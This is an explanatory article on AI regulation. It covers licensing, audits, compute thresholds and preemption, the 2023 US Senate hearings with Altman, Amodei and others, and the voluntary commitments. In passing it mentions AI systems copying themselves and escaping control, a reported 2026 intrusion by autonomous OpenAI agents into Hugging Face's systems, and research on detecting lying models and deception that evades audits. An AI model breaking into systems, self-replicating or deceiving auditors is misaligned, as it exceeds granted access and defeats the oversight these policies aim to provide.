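# What AI companies have asked legislatures for on licensing, audits and safety standards

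## What licences, audits and safety standards require of an AI developer

AI regulation is the set of laws and public rules on how companies build, test and release AI systems. Since 2023 much of the debate has centred on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small group of companies builds them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Legislators worry that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or could escape its developer's control. In 2023 OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency to license advanced models. Since then developers have proposed rules of their own, endorsed some bills and lobbied against others. Their requests vary a great deal, and most of that variation is lost when they are all described as "regulation".

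Part of the record comes from legislative hearings, where a committee invites witnesses, or occasionally compels them, to speak about a subject or a bill. A witness usually files written testimony in advance, makes a short opening statement and then answers members' questions. Members can send more questions afterwards, and the written answers join the hearing record. Some committees put witnesses under oath, which requires them to tell the truth but doesn't turn a chief executive's statement that he supports regulation into an enforceable promise. He hasn't agreed to the text of any bill, so his company can oppose later bills without contradicting his testimony.

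### Licences, notices and duties

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on the subject, sets out increasingly strict options: companies certify themselves against voluntary standards, a regulator can detect and punish violations, or developers need a licence. It concludes that self-regulation alone will probably not be enough for frontier models.

A licence is permission from a public authority, which can refuse or withdraw it. It may cover a company or a single model. A requirement that every model be cleared before it reaches users is called approval before release. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a 2023 framework from US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would require licence-holders to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and would let the regulator audit applicants. *The AI Regulatory Alignment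 Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief, points out that licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria or test standards, which would take months if not years to establish, and that the burden could fall hardest on smaller firms.

Registration requires much less of a developer, which must tell an authority about a model but need not wait for an answer. The notice can still be substantial. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a rule under which developers would give a regulator a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. The regulator would learn a lot but could not restrict deployment unless the legislature gave it more power.

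A safety standard is a required practice or a stated level of safety for judging a developer or a model. A developer might be required to test whether a model helps with biological weapons before releasing it, which is a practice. A rule against releasing any model that gives a novice serious help with such a weapon sets a level, and is far harder to write. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from an advocacy group, argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI has an interest in that claim because it campaigns for stronger law. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington research institute's comparison of rules up to June 2026, similarly finds that the US state bills that became law mostly mirror what the industry already did.

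Courts enforce duties of care and liability. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Liability is the obligation to pay for harm that has happened, often because the defendant breached such a duty. What counts as reasonable steps for a frontier developer remains unsettled.

Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority about specified safety failures within a set time. California's deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident threatens death or serious injury, according to CSIS. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for several lesser harms. Whether an incident must be reported depends on how the rules define it. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach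 triggered no compulsory report, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The table also includes two kinds of check. In a compliance audit, an outsider examines whether a developer follows stated procedures, which are often the developer's own. In a model evaluation, someone tests what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

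| Instrument | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Public authority | Before training or release; later if it reviews the licence | Application, tests, inspections | Yes |
| Approval before release | Public authority | Before each model reaches users | Tests of that model | Yes, model by model |
| Registration | Nobody; the authority receives a notice | At a fixed point in training or release | Facts that the developer files | No |
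| Compliance audit | Outside auditor | Yearly, or after a set event | Records, interviews, sometimes systems | Only if a law or company policy makes release depend on the result |
| Model evaluation | The evaluator reports; someone else acts | Usually before release | The model's behaviour under test | Only if another rule attaches a consequence |
| Safety standard | Its author: legislature, agency, industry body or company | In advance | A judgement of acceptable risk | Only through a licence or other enforcement |
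| Duty of care | Court, sometimes a regulator | Mostly after harm | What the developer knew and did | Rarely, by court order |
| Incident reporting | The developer first, then the authority | After the event | The developer's account | No, unless the authority has other powers |
| Liability | Court | After harm | Proof of harm and cause, often of fault | No, though the prospect of damages may deter one |

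### What an auditor checks, and how deeply

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit severe risks. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. They separate a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, in which the outsider asks whether the framework is good enough for the risks. (They reserve "audit" mostly for checks against legal duties.)

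A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit without deceiving anyone. If the framework only commits the company to test each model for hacking ability and have a vice-president consider the result, the auditor will ask for the test report and the minutes of the meeting. The company passes if both exist, even if the report was alarming and the vice-president did nothing about it. A rival that promised to hold back any model with such a result would fail if it missed one step. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that verification has limited value when a company makes only trivial claims, and they want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well.

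A model evaluator may find a dangerous capability without finding that anyone broke a rule. An evaluation that finds none doesn't show that the company followed its procedures, protected the model from theft or tested the versions that only its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one part of it, such as its best-behaved public product.

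They define verification as confirming a specific claim, evaluation as measuring properties of systems or organisations, and a frontier AI audit as combining the two with deep access to non-public information. They grade audits by how much a sceptical outsider could rely on the result.

| AI Assurance Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can catch | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
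| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test access to versions of one system; some internal documents | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Gaps between paper and practice; concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, logs, decision records, staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs |
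| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models; any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as very uncertain, and some contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 immediately achievable, and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

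How much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model depends on what the auditor is looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's access to the model, number of queries and size. Queries and size mattered more than access when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for another. When the task was to detect lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit. The first two experiments used small classifiers built for the purpose, so the results are limited evidence about auditing a whole company. They do suggest that a statute granting "access" without data or computing power may not give some auditors all they need.

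Elsewhere the word "audit" is used more loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and that the work looked more like evaluation than formal audit. So a company that tells a committee it welcomes audits has not specified who would do them, what access the auditors would have, or whose standard they would apply.

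### Which models a law covers

Most frontier bills decide whom they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. FLOPS, with a final S, measures speed in operations per second. A cluster that sustains 10^20 FLOPS needs about 35 days to complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

A two-line example shows how a threshold works:

- With the line at 10^26, a model that took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP falls under the law.
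- A model that took 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP falls outside it, however similar the two may be.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, acknowledges that thresholds draw a sharp boundary even though most risks vary continuously. Legislators still use compute because it is measurable, available early, and spares small firms. According to CSIS, California's test combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Under the EU's AI Act, models above 10^25 operations are presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models too.

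Compute is a poor measure of danger over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for frontier training compute. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the leaders. Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing thresholds don't count the compute a model uses while it runs, although using more can improve results. Regulators rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

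### One model under five rules

Tarn, an invented developer, has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a new model using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Tarn meets both of California's criteria, and the model's training compute is thirty times the EU threshold. Three weeks before launch, a test shows that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that controls water plants. Safeguards block most, but not all, requests to do this.

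Under a licence that covers each model, Tarn submits the result and may not lawfully launch while it waits for a decision. The authority can refuse, demand more tests, or allow release only to vetted security firms. The weakness of this system is that it relies on the authority's competence, because without a standard for what is too dangerous, officials have to improvise one.

If the law requires only registration, Tarn files its notice, including the test result if the form requires it, and can launch on schedule. An official who is worried by the notice can call the company, but she needs a power from some other law to do more.

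A compliance auditor may not arrive until months later. If Tarn's framework forbids release until safeguards stop this kind of attack, and Tarn launched anyway, the auditor reports a violation. If the framework only requires senior staff to weigh the risk, Tarn passes. The consequences of a bad finding also vary. Homewood and colleagues list options that range from no delay to delaying certain actions until the company complies in every area. The company chooses among these options in a voluntary scheme, but a legislature could make that choice instead.

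A duty of care leaves the launch decision with Tarn but changes the advice its lawyers give. If an attacker uses the model to shut down a water plant, the injured can sue, and a judge or jury will consider what a reasonable developer would have done with that test result. Delaying the launch or strengthening safeguards would help Tarn's case. An outside audit might also help, and Brundage and colleagues expect such audits to serve as evidence of reasonable care. If no harm follows, there will probably be no lawsuit.

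Lastly, suppose that Tarn has only made a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no statute requires, to withhold models above a certain level of danger. Its executives decide whether this model exceeds that level. They can keep the promise at real cost, reinterpret it, or announce a new one. Customers, staff and journalists may object, and their objections can matter, but they cannot prevent the launch.

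An incident-reporting rule on the SB 53 pattern would add little at this stage, because a worrying test result is not yet an incident.

### When federal law displaces state law

In the United States a developer may face state and federal rules at once. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Under ceiling preemption, it is also the maximum. Suppose that Congress requires incident reports within 72 hours and one state requires them within 24:

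- Floor: the state's rule stands, and Tarn must report there within 24 hours.
- Ceiling: the state's rule falls, and Tarn has 72 hours everywhere.

A federal bill must also specify which state laws it displaces. It could displace only state reporting deadlines, every state law on frontier models, or the right to sue in state court. ARI wants any displacement limited to functions that Congress expressly takes over, with claims for injury left intact. A company that asks for "one national standard" has not said which of these it wants. If the federal rule is weak and states cannot require more, the company could have fewer duties than it has today.

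## The 2023 Senate hearings: calls for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. By mid-September they had held two more hearings and published a plan for a law centred on a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it.

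Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI systems. All three wanted Congress to act, but they disagreed about whether it should regulate the technology or its uses, and whether regulation required a new agency.

### What Altman asked for

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, pressed each witness for two or three specific rules in plain English. Altman's answer, in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), had three parts:

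- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
- Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts would audit whether the model met those standards.

Together these proposals amount to approval before release. Altman's "audit" was mostly model evaluation, and he didn't ask for a compliance audit of OpenAI.

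Altman's written request was looser than his spoken one. When speaking to the senators, he suggested combining licensing with testing requirements. In the written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities, along with incentives for full compliance. Registration alone could satisfy the written request, but it can't stop a release and would fall well short of the list he gave Kennedy.

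Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models the law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, and gave two examples off the cuff: persuading or manipulating people, and helping to create novel biological agents.

The first example, persuasion, is hard to reconcile with the rest of his testimony. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had described the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns, partly because of the election due the following year. But when Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, questioned the need for a licensing scheme, he told her that it was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can do, and not for what models could do in 2023.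 A scheme triggered by persuasion alone might have covered OpenAI's existing products, while one limited to far more powerful systems would not yet have applied to the company.

Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that smaller companies, independent researchers and open-source projects, which let others use and modify their models, should have lighter rules. He also rejected a recent open letter's call for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He wanted audits, adversarial testing and standards that a model would have to meet before training instead. Taken literally, that is stricter than requiring approval before release, because a developer could need clearance before the model exists.

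Altman told the senators that OpenAI already engaged external experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing a new system. His written account is more modest. It describes outside experts who looked for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4, a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, of the model's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions, and audit reports on the company's security controls. None of these is an audit of how OpenAI decided that GPT-4 was safe enough to release.

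### IBM's case against a new agency, and Marcus's case for one

Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", IBM's term for rules for particular uses of AI. The law would define the most dangerous uses and apply the strictest rules to them. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system. Companies using AI for high-risk purposes would have to assess its effects, including bias, and attest that they had done so.

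Under such a law, a bank that used a language model to help decide on loans would have to test the system for discrimination, but the developer of the underlying model wouldn't need permission to train or release it. Montgomery argued that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and that Congress should not slow action on present risks. She also said IBM had long supported liability based on a standard of reasonable care.

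PBS's *Watch live* reported that she disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals in her prepared remarks. Under questioning, her position was less firm. She told Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, that she didn't think there should be an agency to regulate the technology, but that some AI tools might need a licence. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked if she could envision a need for a specialised agency to monitor AI, she agreed.

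Two senators found weaknesses in IBM's approach. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that the existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery accepted this. Hirono pointed out that the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to classify a general-purpose model by use. IBM's approach works best when a company has chosen a purpose for the system and can be held responsible for it, and gives much less protection against an anonymous user who wants help with a weapon.

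Google also preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency. In 2023 it proposed that a central technical body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, should advise the regulators of each sector. A health regulator would oversee medical AI, and a financial regulator would oversee AI in banking. This makes good use of their expertise, but it may leave no regulator responsible for a model that isn't built for any one sector.

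Marcus wanted more government oversight than anyone else on the panel. In answer to Kennedy, he first called for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines. A developer would present a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge it. He also asked for an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and for public funding of research on trustworthy AI. Elsewhere in the hearing, he proposed a Cabinet-level organisation in the United States and an international one.

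The number of users would be central to Marcus's review. A company might release a model to a million or even ten million people without outside scrutiny, but not to 100 million. This test suits the harms he stressed most, such as mass misinformation and bad medical advice, which grow with the audience, but it suits biological weapons poorly, because one capable user may be enough.

### How the senators responded

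Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called the hearing historic and said he couldn't recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. But he doubted that Congress could respond quickly or expertly enough, and he asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad. Altman answered that few companies could obtain enough advanced chips and that the United States had power over the firms that supplied them, so it could set standards that other countries would have to work with.

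Graham was the senator most ready to support a licensing agency. He said nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses them. He wanted an agency more nimble than Congress that could issue and revoke licences, and Altman agreed with each point. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had also concluded that an agency was needed, because Congress could never keep pace with the technology.

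Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway, and that some part of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. He liked the clarity of Marcus's FDA proposal but wasn't sure he agreed with it. He then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

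Hawley thought agencies usually came under the control of the interests they were supposed to regulate. He suggested instead a federal right of action that would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue. Altman thought people could already sue OpenAI, and said he would welcome clearer laws. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance over misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation was a powerful tool.

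Blumenthal had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would outmaneuver them if they lacked money and scientific expertise. He had also heard many industries claim that "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", but this time he sensed a genuine willingness to take part. That was a reasonable impression of the witnesses in May 2023, but by 2025 Altman was arguing against requiring approval before release.

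### July 2023: Amodei asks for tests that a model can fail

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was the industry witness at the second hearing, on 25 July. Days earlier, seven companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Blumenthal called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable. Amodei said that Congress could go further by making tests compulsory.

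*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) based its case on a six-month study, conducted with biosecurity experts, of whether language models could help people misuse biology. Some steps in such misuse require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. The researchers found that the models of the day could fill in some of those steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that within two to three years models might supply all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. He only outlined the findings and offered senators a private briefing. Withholding the details was sensible, but it prevented outsiders from judging the extrapolation from his testimony.

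Amodei proposed that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. The checkpoints would let a developer deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. The tests would prioritize national security risks but could also cover bias, privacy, child safety and an AI system's capacity to escape control. Amodei accepted that strict standards could slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He also wanted frontier developers to meet strict cybersecurity standards so that nobody could steal their models.

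Amodei suggested that NIST oversee the process and did not ask for a licensing agency. Requiring a model to pass a test before release still amounts to requiring approval. Amodei chose NIST because its mandate is measurement and evaluation, but he did not explain how it would get the authority to block a release.

He was more candid than most advocates of testing about its limits. He said developers could not easily discover everything a model might do without first releasing it widely, which is when the danger arises. He warned that if nobody could measure the risk, the new regulatory system would be a rubber stamp (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He therefore asked for public money for the science of testing.

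The other two witnesses were academics, and both supported licensing outright. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, wanted licences for people and organisations, with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm. He estimated that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI perhaps a hundredfold, but he gave no calculation at the hearing, so this is best read as an expert's guess. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported licensing, third-party testing and a national agency. He also wanted authorities to recall systems that broke the rules, and a compulsory off-switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.

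Blumenthal had by then concluded that Congress needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he wanted the agency to fund research on countermeasures as well as enforce rules. Hawley was more interested in who owned the technology. He pressed Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic. The press had reported it as $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, and Amodei said that this sounded broadly correct. Hawley also complained that Congress talked a lot about regulating large technology companies and then did nothing. Hendrix records him asking whether the leaders of both parties would be willing to act.

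### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley responded in early September with a framework for a future bill. It was a short statement of principles, so it had no definitions, deadlines or penalties. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal has five clauses. The law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) summarised the framework on 7 September.

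| Clause | What it would require | What a bill would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by an independent oversight body | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses, register with the body and meet licence conditions. The body can audit applicants and monitors AI's economic effects. | Which models need a licence, and whether a bad test result blocks release |
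| Legal accountability for harms | The body and injured people can both take companies to court. Congress bans certain harms directly, such as sexual deepfakes of real people made without their consent. | What the injured must prove, and how much they can recover |
| National security and international competition | Export controls and sanctions limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. | Whether publishing a model online counts as a transfer |
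| Transparency | Developers disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers data for evaluation. Users learn when they are dealing with AI. A public database covers models and serious incidents. | How much detail developers must give, and what they may keep secret |
| Consumers and children | People get notice and human review when AI makes important decisions about them, and control over their personal data. Generative AI involving children faces strict limits. | Which decisions count, and what the limits are |

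The licensing clause covers sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The first category follows Altman's approach of regulating models by their power, and the second follows IBM's approach of regulating them by their use. But the clause names GPT-4, which OpenAI had already released, even though Altman had told Hirono that licensing wasn't needed for what models could do in 2023.

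The clause also required less than either chief executive had proposed in how it treated testing. Altman and Amodei had both described tests that a model had to pass, but under the clause a licence would depend on whether the developer maintained a testing programme. A developer whose tests gave alarming results could still argue that it was free to release the model, unless the bill also set a standard for results or let the oversight body judge whether the developer's risk management was good enough.

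The second clause was Hawley's answer to captured agencies. If the oversight body went easy on a company, people the company had injured could still sue. The framework would also make clear that AI companies could not rely on Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. *Oversight of AI*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the right to sue could bring a spate of lawsuits. A company might well prefer getting a licence from a single agency to facing those lawsuits, particularly if the licence helped it defend itself in court.

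The licensing clause included other safeguards against capture. Strong conflict-of-interest rules would make it harder for the body's staff to move back and forth between the regulator and the companies. Congress would also consider letting state attorneys general enforce the law. These safeguards did not address Blumenthal's worry about expertise, and strict conflict rules could even make experts harder to recruit, since many of the people who understood frontier models best worked for the companies that built them.

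Supporters of licensing recognised that the hardest drafting was still to be done. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, published by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured licensing, argued that a bill must include specific criteria for which systems needed a licence, and proposed thresholds that the oversight body could adjust later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also noted that a licensing scheme would need to define its key elements.

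### Microsoft's licensed data centres

The subcommittee met again on 12 September. The witnesses were Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). Smith and Dally were useful witnesses on a licensing law because their companies controlled resources that frontier developers needed. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and supercomputers, and Nvidia's chips were the standard equipment for training large models.

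Microsoft had published its own blueprint for AI regulation in May. Like Altman, it wanted licences for highly capable models, and also for the data centres that ran them.

A data-centre licence would give the authorities a second place to intervene. The operator might have to secure the building and its networks, find out who its customers were, and refuse to run a model that lacked its own licence. Inspectors can visit a large data centre, whereas a model is a set of files that somebody can copy. However, a developer could avoid these requirements by using a data centre in a country without similar rules.

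Microsoft stood to gain from this arrangement as well as bear its costs. It already ran large data centres and had the staff to satisfy an inspector, which a smaller competitor might not have. Legislators would therefore have needed an independent estimate of what compliance would cost a smaller operator, although Microsoft's potential gain isn't evidence that the proposal was insincere or mistaken.

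### The argument for licensing, and its critics

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, made the fullest argument for treating frontier models differently. Several co-authors worked at AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper discusses licensing as one option for enforcing safety standards, and its argument for government intervention has four main steps. Much of that argument overlaps with the Senate witnesses' testimony, as do the objections to it.

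Anderljung and colleagues begin by claiming that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer trains a model to be more capable in general and may only find out afterwards that it has become good at something harmful. If so, a law that applies only after a harmful use will come too late, and somebody should examine the model beforehand. Amodei's biology study illustrated this concern.

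IBM's approach regulates how AI is used, since harm occurs when somebody uses a system in a particular setting, and a licensing examiner can't foresee every setting. The more damaging objection to licensing, which Amodei raised himself, is that tests may miss the abilities that matter, so that a licence gives false assurance. He proposed funding better tests and repeating them throughout training. That is a good reason to start testing early, but a weaker reason to make release depend on the tests before anyone knows how reliable they are. A legislature could still begin with the few dangers that evaluators know how to measure.

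The next step in the argument is that developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is available. Altman conceded something close to this, and he wrote in his testimony that GPT-4 refused requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time. With millions of users, even a small failure rate produces many harmful answers. A developer can fix the fault after most of them, but that doesn't help if one answer contributes to a catastrophe.

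Hawley's alternative was to make developers liable for harm. This has an advantage, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that officials didn't think to test for. Marcus's reply that courts are slow is persuasive for ordinary harms. Catastrophic harms raise another problem, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Legislators can also combine licensing with liability, as the senators' framework did.

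Anderljung and colleagues add that a model's capabilities are hard to contain, because thieves can steal a model and a developer can't recall one it has published. Bengio told the Senate that training a large model cost around $100 million, but that anyone with a published model could adapt it to a new task very cheaply. He suggested that governments stop companies from publishing more large models.

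Meta and open-source developers had the most to lose from such a rule. Meta published its Llama 2 model in July 2023 for others to download and modify. Defenders of open release argue that it lets outside researchers find faults, gives smaller companies models to build on, and keeps a few firms from controlling AI. A licence that required a developer to monitor every user, or to withdraw a model on request, would in effect forbid open release, because the developer can do neither once people have downloaded the files.

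Altman replied that models below the threshold should be exempt. This would protect small projects, but not a company that wants to publish a model close to the frontier, as Meta did. The two sides disagreed about the facts of publishing such models as well as about values. Openness does little to justify publishing a model that would give real help to someone building a weapon. But if the model adds little to what a search engine provides, a ban gives up the benefits of openness and prevents little harm. There was little public evidence on this question in 2023. Even Amodei, who was warning of the danger, said that the models of the day helped only incompletely and unreliably.

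A related objection was that an American licence doesn't bind a Chinese laboratory. Altman himself named slower American progress as one of the risks of a new agency, and Blumenthal also worried that the rest of the world would not wait. Altman and Amodei both gave answers that depend on export controls working. Altman pointed to American influence over chips, and Amodei wanted to secure the supply chain first, which would give the United States room to impose strict standards at home.

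The last step in the argument is that companies can't be left to enforce the standards on themselves. Marcus told the senators that the large technology companies' preferred plan amounted to asking for trust, and that companies drift from their missions when so much money is at stake. Russell said no when asked in July whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself.

Critics of licensing could accept all of that and still oppose an agency because they feared regulatory capture, in which the companies would come to control it. Marcus described rules that would look like action but be so burdensome that only large firms could comply, keeping small competitors out. Hawley feared that an agency would gradually come to serve the firms it supervised.

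A threshold partly answers Marcus's version of the objection. If only a handful of developers need a licence, a start-up that builds a scheduling assistant would not need one. But the start-up that matters most for competition is one trying to catch up with the leaders. It would reach the threshold with fewer lawyers and safety staff than OpenAI, and would have to satisfy a regulator whose idea of good practice had probably come from OpenAI. Altman acknowledged that regulation had often burdened small firms in this way. He also told Booker that few companies would be able to train frontier models anyway because of the cost. If he was right, a licence would add only a little to the existing barrier.

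Hawley's version is harder to address with a provision in a bill. Conflict-of-interest rules, state enforcement and private lawsuits all give someone other than the agency a way to act, but they don't give the agency knowledge. Russell warned that no government body would match the resources going into building AI systems, so officials would depend on the companies to explain their own models. Altman's offer to recommend people to run the agency that would regulate his company was friendly and probably well meant, but it showed how early that dependence could begin.

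The critics made the stronger argument about how an agency might fail, but their preferred alternatives also had serious gaps. Sector regulators might have no authority over a general-purpose model before someone used it, and courts would mostly act after the harm. Neither offered a way to stop the release of a model known to be dangerous.

### The closed forum and the missing bill

On 13 September, a day after the third hearing, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted the first of his AI Insight Forums, where senators met executives and other experts behind closed doors. The subcommittee's hearings, by contrast, were public, and witnesses testified under oath. People may speak more frankly in a closed meeting, but outsiders get no full record to compare with a company's later conduct.

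No licensing bill advanced. The hearings suggest several reasons, though it is unclear from them which mattered most. Senators agreed that Congress had acted too late on social media, which made them sound more united than they were. Graham and Welch wanted an agency, Hawley had more faith in courts, and Kennedy was unconvinced by the one form of prior review he singled out. The companies were also divided. OpenAI and Microsoft supported licences, IBM and Google preferred existing regulators, and Meta had reason to oppose any scheme that restricted open release. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests under a body with no obvious power to enforce them.

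The framework also gave senators little to vote on, because it included no budget for the agency, no precise definition of the models it covered and no standard for refusing a licence. A year later, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed and not enacted.

Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill in September 2025 that settled some of those questions. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal evaluation programme. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would be fined $1 million a day.

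## Voluntary commitments and the European Union's AI Act, 2023 to 2025

While the US Senate was discussing a licensing agency, the White House sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The European Union was already negotiating a binding law, the AI Act, and some of the companies that made the voluntary commitments were lobbying to narrow it.

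### What the companies promised

The first White House commitment was to internal and external red-teaming, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful. The White House described the testing as "carried out in part by independent experts". The companies had promised some outside model evaluation but no compliance audit. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They also left open how much access the experts would get and whether a bad result would delay a release.

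The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful overall than their developer's own previous best, so it also applied to companies behind the frontier. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Companies made more detailed promises in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The first 16 signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and the Emirati company G42. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which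 a severe risk became intolerable, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

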